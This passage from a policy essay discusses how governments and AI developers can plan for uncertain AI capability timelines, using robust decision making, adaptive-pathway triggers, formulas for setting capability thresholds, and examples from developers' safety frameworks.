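He also warns against choosing the plan that minimises regret. Someone who spends four years on a book and then sees AI overtake it will feel foolish, but the decision may still have been right given the probabilities. The planner with the three-year deviation is instead tempted to delay, because being ready in August 2028 will look like a waste in nine cases out of ten. Aiming for the median date lowers the chance of idle equipment to one in two but more than doubles the expected cost.

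Ord recommends a portfolio in which some people work on what would help if AI arrives next year, while others build institutions that will matter only in ten years. Each person can specialise according to their skills and opportunities, as long as somebody covers each plausible period. A government agency has less freedom to specialise if no other body would do the work it leaves out.

### The case for planning mainly for early arrival

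Critics who prefer to focus on early dates mostly accept that the date is very uncertain, but they argue that work aimed at early arrival does more good. Multiplier's *Timelines to what*, a reply that builds on Ord's essay, weights each period by how many important decisions people will make about AI during it and how much one person can influence them.

Its example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree makes each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036, after which the degree has no effect. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because five years of work with the degree, each worth 1.4 ordinary years, add up to the seven ordinary years the person would have worked without it.

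Multiplier then uses weights from Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the important decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Without the degree, the person's work through 2036 covers 60% of those decisions. With it, the person misses the first 15% but covers the other 45% with 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to 63%, so getting the degree is slightly better.

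The last step is to adjust for influence. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and it is easier to aim work at companies, techniques and political leaders that already exist. Multiplier therefore counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. With this adjustment, the period before 2029 has 44% of the total weight, and working immediately scores 87, well above the 60 for taking the degree.

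The factor of three is weakly supported, because it comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay says the figures may be totally wrong. But the conclusion doesn't need a factor that large. The degree is the worse choice as soon as work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. However, the example covers only a 40% improvement. If a degree or a new organisation made someone three times as effective, it would be the better choice even with the factor of three.

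The planner can make the same adjustment in the cost rule by changing b. If lateness costs 27a a year instead of 9a when the milestone arrives before 2029, the best date for the planner with the three-year deviation moves from August 2028 to February 2027. That is much too soon for a two-year preparation, so the planner would have to look for quicker measures.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, questions whether early dates always give people more influence. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Later dates allow more time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow 2.6-fold to 9-fold in ten years. But governments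 and other funders would probably be doing more by then, leaving fewer neglected opportunities.

The note also estimates that, if humanity keeps control of AI, the future is worth 30–50% more when automation arrives in 2035 than when it arrives in 2027. A main reason is that a very early and fast transition could concentrate power among a few people. So someone trying to prevent an AI takeover has more influence in the 2027 case only if they can reduce the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as in the 2035 case. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once. Funders probably have more influence if AI research is automated closer to ten years from now, because new projects need time before they can use large sums. Efforts to improve the future in other ways probably matter most if automation is more than ten years away. These estimates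 depend on judgments about politics and values that no capability trend can settle, but they are a good reason not to give everyone the same advice.

How much a slow project loses if AI arrives early also depends on whether it is useful unfinished. *Broad Timelines* treats a late book as having no value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research programme can be useful if AI arrives early, because people could direct capable AI systems to continue it. Without that start, they would have to rely more on the systems' own judgment about what to study. This argument applies to research that an AI system can pick up from written notes, but much less to a half-built testing centre.

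## Plans that do not rest on one date

The cost rule for choosing a readiness date requires a probability for every possible arrival date. Kokotajlo's and Ord's medians are eight years apart, and no measurement available now would settle which is closer. This is deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities. People who plan flood defences and water supplies have faced it for decades and have two methods that work without an agreed forecast.

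### Testing plans against many futures

Robust decision making came out of RAND, an American policy research organisation. A conventional analysis begins with a forecast and then looks for the best plan under it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that under deep uncertainty this "predict-then-act" approach tends to fail in one of two ways. Either people cannot agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or they commit to a forecast that turns out wrong. Robust decision making begins with the plans instead:

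1. List the plans, what each should achieve and what could affect it.
2. Calculate how each plan performs in many different futures, without first deciding which futures are likely.
3. Find the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Revise the plans to cover those conditions and repeat the test.

An early study of climate policy compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 simulated futures. Every simulation reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Moss's four curves for AI capability also fit the past about equally well and then diverge. The climate researchers looked for a policy that did well in most of the simulations instead of trying to pick the right simulation. They found that a combination of taxes and subsidies did.

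The steps also work for the agency's testing centre. Suppose the best time horizon is 40 hours when the agency decides, and it needs the centre by the time systems reach 2,000 hours, or one working year. Growth may be fast (four months per doubling), slow (seven months) or stalled at 40 hours. A year of idle readiness costs a, a year of lateness costs 9a, and the agency is planning for the next five years. It has three plans:

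- **Build now.** The centre is ready in 18 months.
- **Wait a year.** The agency then starts the 18-month project if the horizon is still growing.
- **Prepare now and build later.** The agency spends nine months getting a site, staff and legal powers, which leaves nine months of construction. It tests the best systems every three months and starts construction when one reaches 250 hours. Until then, keeping everything on standby costs 0.2a a year.

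The table gives the cost of each plan, assuming the agency's tests detect the 250-hour level as late as they can. It leaves out construction costs, which would count further against building now.

| Plan | Fast growth | Slow growth | Stalled growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.4a | 1.8a | 3.5a |
| Wait a year | 5.6a | 0.8a | 0 |
| Prepare now and build later | 0.2a | 1.1a | 1.0a |

Preparing now is cheaper than building now in all three futures. It costs more than waiting if growth is slow or stalled, but far less if growth is fast. Even if the only alternative to fast growth is a stall, preparing has a lower expected cost than waiting as long as the chance of fast growth is above 16%. An official who puts that chance at 30% and one who puts it at 80% can therefore both support preparing now.

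Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the same future. The largest regret is 3.5a for building now, 5.3a for waiting and 1.0a for preparing. A planner who looks only at the largest regret may choose a plan because of one very unlikely future. Many analysts prefer to count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below a tolerable limit.

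The third step is to look for conditions under which the plans fail, starting with the assumption that danger begins at 2,000 hours. A centre that takes 18 months from today is ready in time only if the dangerous level is above about 900 hours with fast growth, or about 240 hours with slow growth. If the dangerous level is 167 hours, all three plans are late at both growth rates, because systems reach it in 8 months with fast growth and 14 with slow growth. A full analysis would test thousands of such combinations by computer and use a statistical program to find simple descriptions of the ones that fail.

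The agency can then revise its plan. It could, for example, sign agreements with universities and private laboratories to assemble a temporary testing team within six months. Even with fast growth, the team would be ready about two months before systems reached 167 hours. The next round of tests would probably reveal a different weakness in the plan, such as developers refusing to give the team access to their models.

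### Deciding in advance what will change the plan

The 250-hour level is a trigger, a measured capability level at which a prepared action begins. The second method, adaptive pathways, relies on triggers. Planners set out several sequences of actions and decide in advance which observable signs will be their cue to move from one action to the next.

London's flood planners used this method. The Thames Barrier, which is movable, was designed to last until 2030. According to *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*, the planners needed a strategy for the rest of the century but were deeply uncertain about future water levels, and they had to choose among long-lived works that would be expensive to reverse. *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London* extends the analysis to 2300 and identifies two sea-level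 thresholds. At the first, the city needs pumps beside the movable barrier to drain the river. At the second, only a permanently closed barrier, with pumps to remove the river's entire flow, can prevent flooding. The planners can prepare for both without knowing when the sea will reach either level.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains how to choose the signs, using the Dutch flood programme as an example. A planner first identifies the conditions under which the current plan will stop working, then counts back by the lead time of the next action to find the latest moment to decide. A useful sign appears before that moment. It must also be measurable, reliable, convincing to the officials who have to act on it, and suited to the way their institutions work.

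These requirements can conflict. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signs of changing conditions, such as sea level, from signs of poor performance, such as flood damage. Changes in conditions often show up earlier and with less noise, but damage may be more convincing. For AI, a measured time horizon is a sign of changing conditions, and a serious accident is a sign of poor performance. A government that acts only after an accident will have strong public support but will have lost the time it needed to prepare.

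The agency's pathway could have three signs:

- **A system reaches 250 hours.** The agency starts construction. This happens after about 11 months if growth is fast, after 19 months if it is slow, and never if it has stalled.
- **The best horizon doesn't grow for a year.** The agency gives up the site and the standby staff. Even with slow growth, the horizon should more than triple in a year, which is enough for METR's test to detect. This sign cuts the cost of a stall from 1.0a to 0.2a, but the agency would need the full 18 months again if growth resumed.
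- **A leading developer reports that AI now does most of its research.** The agency calls in the temporary team at once, because growth may be about to speed up.

The first two signs work only below the test ceiling, because the agency can miss a crossed trigger once the test is saturated. If the ceiling is below 250 hours, the agency should choose a lower trigger that it can measure and accept a longer idle period.

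### What RAND has done for AI

RAND's recent papers favour this kind of planning. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He recommends using several models and seeking solutions that hold up across them. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, makes a similar case for national security, arguing that prediction fails when planners need it most, in complex situations with many options and uncertainties that are hard to express as probabilities.

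Two RAND papers apply similar ideas to AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. It recommends making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, which would keep more options open for US leaders.

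Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, considers four scenarios between radical abundance and catastrophe. In all four, advanced AI brings large benefits, but the amount of damage from accidents and misuse varies. A country that develops the technology second but handles the damage better could end up ahead, because the outcome depends on the benefits minus the damage. Jackson expects resilience to matter more as the damage becomes more severe or spreads more easily.

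Nobody appears to have published a full robust decision analysis of an AI policy, which would test plans against thousands of simulated futures. RAND lists water resources, energy and coastal protection among the areas where it uses the method. For AI, it has run crisis exercises with human participants. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Girven, a co-author, describes a wider programme of 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine scenarios, and says its purpose is preparedness rather than prediction.

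Exercises can show what officials find difficult in a particular crisis, including delays and misunderstandings that a computer model would miss. However, 52 sessions are too few to test thousands of combinations and find the ones in which a policy fails. A computer analysis of AI policy would also need a model that connects capability to harm, and the evidence for that connection is limited. The climate researchers, by contrast, could check their simulations against 50 years of economic data.

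Some preparations may not need such an analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research, who strongly supported "no-regrets" actions that do not depend on a confident forecast. The report's policy options include independent government testing, contingency plans and agreements to share information with developers. Haasnoot and colleagues use the term "low-regret", which is more accurate because even the agency's cheapest preparations cost something if growth stalls.

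### How low to set a trigger

AI systems keep improving while planners prepare, so the trigger has to be well below the dangerous level. A planner can calculate the gap from the lead time L, the interval between tests Δ, the doubling time D and the likely measurement error.

In the worst case, a system is just below the trigger when the agency tests it. The agency finds out that systems have crossed the trigger only at the next test, Δ later, and then needs L to finish the preparation. During that time the horizon grows by a factor of 2^((L+Δ)/D). The test may also understate the horizon. Here k is the largest factor by which the real horizon might exceed the measured one, the reverse of its earlier meaning. The real horizon when the preparation is complete could then be as high as

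trigger × k × 2^((L+Δ)/D)

Setting this equal to the dangerous level and solving for the trigger gives

trigger = dangerous level / (k × 2^((L+Δ)/D))

If the dangerous level is 167 hours, k is 2, the lead time is 12 months and the agency tests every three months, the trigger is about 19 hours with a doubling time of seven months and 6 hours with a doubling time of four months. The table changes only the lead time.

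| Lead time | Trigger at 7 months per doubling | Trigger at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 hours | 30 hours |
| 6 months | 34 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 months | 19 hours | 6 hours |
| 18 months | 10 hours | 2 hours |

When growth is faster, measurement error shifts the milestone date less, but the agency has to act at a lower measured level. A twofold error moves the date by seven months at the slower growth rate and by four months at the faster one. During the 15 months of testing and preparation, however, the horizon grows about fourfold at the slower rate and about 13-fold at the faster one. To allow for both this growth and a twofold error, the agency has to set the trigger at about 1/9 of the dangerous level at the slower rate and about 1/27 at the faster one.

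The best horizon is 40 hours, so systems have passed every trigger in the table except the first, which is 46 hours. Of the triggers for an 18-month project, systems passed the two-hour one in 2025 and the ten-hour one in early 2026.

Shortening the lead time is often the easiest way to raise the trigger. If the trend doubles every four months, cutting the lead time by four months raises the trigger as much as removing a twofold measurement error. Testing every month instead of every three months helps less, raising the trigger from six hours to about nine hours.

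The agency also has to choose a doubling time before it knows the real one. If it sets the 12-month trigger at 19 hours and growth is fast, it could finish six months late. If it sets the trigger at 6 hours and growth is slow, it will finish 11 to 21 months early. When finishing a year late costs nine times as much as finishing a year early, the delay costs up to 4.8a and finishing early costs at most 1.8a. The agency should then use the faster rate unless it considers fast growth quite unlikely.

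### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies already use triggers. Mengesha describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability levels at which they require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had several parts of the formula. It measured progress in effective compute, training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. The tests were meant to give warning with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute.

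A model's compute could grow fourfold between tests, which left a factor of 1.5 from the sixfold margin for everything else. At Whitfill and colleagues' rate of a 37% longer horizon for each doubling of compute, the full margin corresponds to a horizon roughly 2.2 times longer. That growth would take eight months if the horizon doubled every seven months, and less than five if it doubled every four. After a three-month testing interval, Anthropic would have had about five months to complete its safeguards at the slower pace and less than two at the faster one, with no allowance for measurement error.

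That margin looks thin, but the policy also included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready. A developer that pauses stops the growth of its own systems while it prepares, so it needs a much smaller margin. An outside agency cannot rely on one developer's pause, because other developers may continue.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version kept risk assessment, now as Risk Reports, and added roadmaps for safety work, but it dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha's description of companies making firm commitments to halt is therefore out of date for Anthropic. Without a pause, development continues for the whole time it takes to build safeguards, so the company needs either a wider margin or safeguards it can complete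 faster.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how little time is left to act when a trigger comes late. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. According to Reuters, OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began a limited release, with the full cyber capabilities restricted to a small group of testers.

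Acting when a company "cannot rule out" a level is cautious because it relies on the upper end of the uncertainty. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, with a central estimate of 12 hours. An agency with a trigger of 40 hours would have acted if it used the upper end, but not if it used the central estimate. But OpenAI's announcement came less than four weeks before the release began, so it was useful only for safeguards that were nearly complete.

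An earlier signal came in February 2026, when OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber capabilities, the level below Critical, as a precaution. An outside organisation that started a 12-month preparation then would still have finished about five months after OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A lower trigger makes missed alarms less likely and false alarms more likely. False alarms damage the agency's credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, according to Mengesha, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

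The value of k determines how often measurement error causes a missed alarm. If the test's 95% interval extends a factor of two either way and k is set at 2, a system at twice the trigger level scores below the trigger about one time in 40. A system exactly at the trigger scores below it half the time. A system at half the trigger level sets off a false alarm about one time in 40. If the agency tests ten such systems and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 22%.

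The agency could reduce false alarms by waiting for a second test to confirm the first. If that adds three months, the agency has to lower the trigger by a quarter if capability doubles every seven months, or by two fifths if it doubles every four. Repeating the same test also repeats any error in its choice of tasks. A test with different tasks, run in the same week, would be more informative and cause less delay.

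A planner can also match the cost of a response to the strength of the evidence. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend starting studies when signals are weak and major works when they are strong. When Dutch planners saw signs that the sea might rise faster than in their scenarios, they commissioned more research and did not change the construction schedule. Similarly, the agency could respond to one high score by ordering a second test and recruiting staff, and wait for confirmation before starting construction. The recruiting would shorten the lead time even if the high score turned out to be wrong.

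Analysts know how weak a piece of evidence is, but their leaders can receive a summary with most of the doubts removed. Popper describes this as "uncertainty absorption", a term from the economist Herbert Simon. A horizon of "5 to 66 hours" can easily become "12 hours" by the time it reaches a minister. If analysts include the measurement error in the trigger beforehand, the minister only needs to know whether systems have crossed it.

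Triggers also need revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes policy thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and recommends procedures for changing both their values and the measures behind them. METR has changed its tasks twice in 2026, so a law that fixed a trigger in hours on the original test would already need updating. The agency should still set the conditions for revision in writing beforehand, because otherwise it will face pressure to raise the trigger just as systems approach it.

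Mengesha wants developers, governments and infrastructure operators to file their planned responses in a shared registry before a crisis. They would specify the trigger, the action and the resources they would commit, and some might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The proposal draws on experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. A registry would let each organisation know what the others intended to do, even if the threshold remained unknown.

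### Acting on incomplete evidence

Governments have to choose triggers and preparations before they have good evidence about the danger, because AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may lead to measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) draws on the report's 2026 edition and concludes that good policy cannot depend on a single forecast of progress to 2030.

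The main objection is that the dilemma gives no rule for how much evidence is enough, so opponents of a measure can cite the danger of acting too soon and supporters can cite the danger of waiting. Using the cost ratio and the trigger formula narrows the disagreement, because both sides must then state how bad each mistake would be and how long preparation takes.

Governments can also adopt the "evidence-seeking" policy that *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends, and continually gather information about AI's capabilities, trends and effects. A duty to report accidents, for example, burdens developers much less than a ban and gives the government better grounds for its next decision. Reporting works less well if capabilities change abruptly, a possibility the paper also raises, because the reports then describe systems that developers have already replaced.

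The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They would rely less on forecasts and more on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause or date. Their suggestions include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and helping defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a single failure or abuse of power could then do more damage.

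Much of this work would be useful whether growth is fast, slow or stalled, so it suits robust decision making. Mengesha adds that even prevention that works 99% of the time will eventually fail, so society needs some ability to respond.

The main objection to relying on resilience is that some harms may leave no chance to recover, and others may arrive before the defences are ready. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would give institutions time to learn from smaller failures. If they are wrong, resilience has the same lead-time problem as the testing centre. If hospitals need three years to replace vulnerable software, the time horizon would grow 35-fold in that time if it doubles every seven months, and 512-fold if it doubles every four. Hospitals already need protection from ordinary cyberattacks, so they have little reason to wait for a trigger.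 A government would still need measures to prevent irreversible harms, and would have to decide when to begin them.
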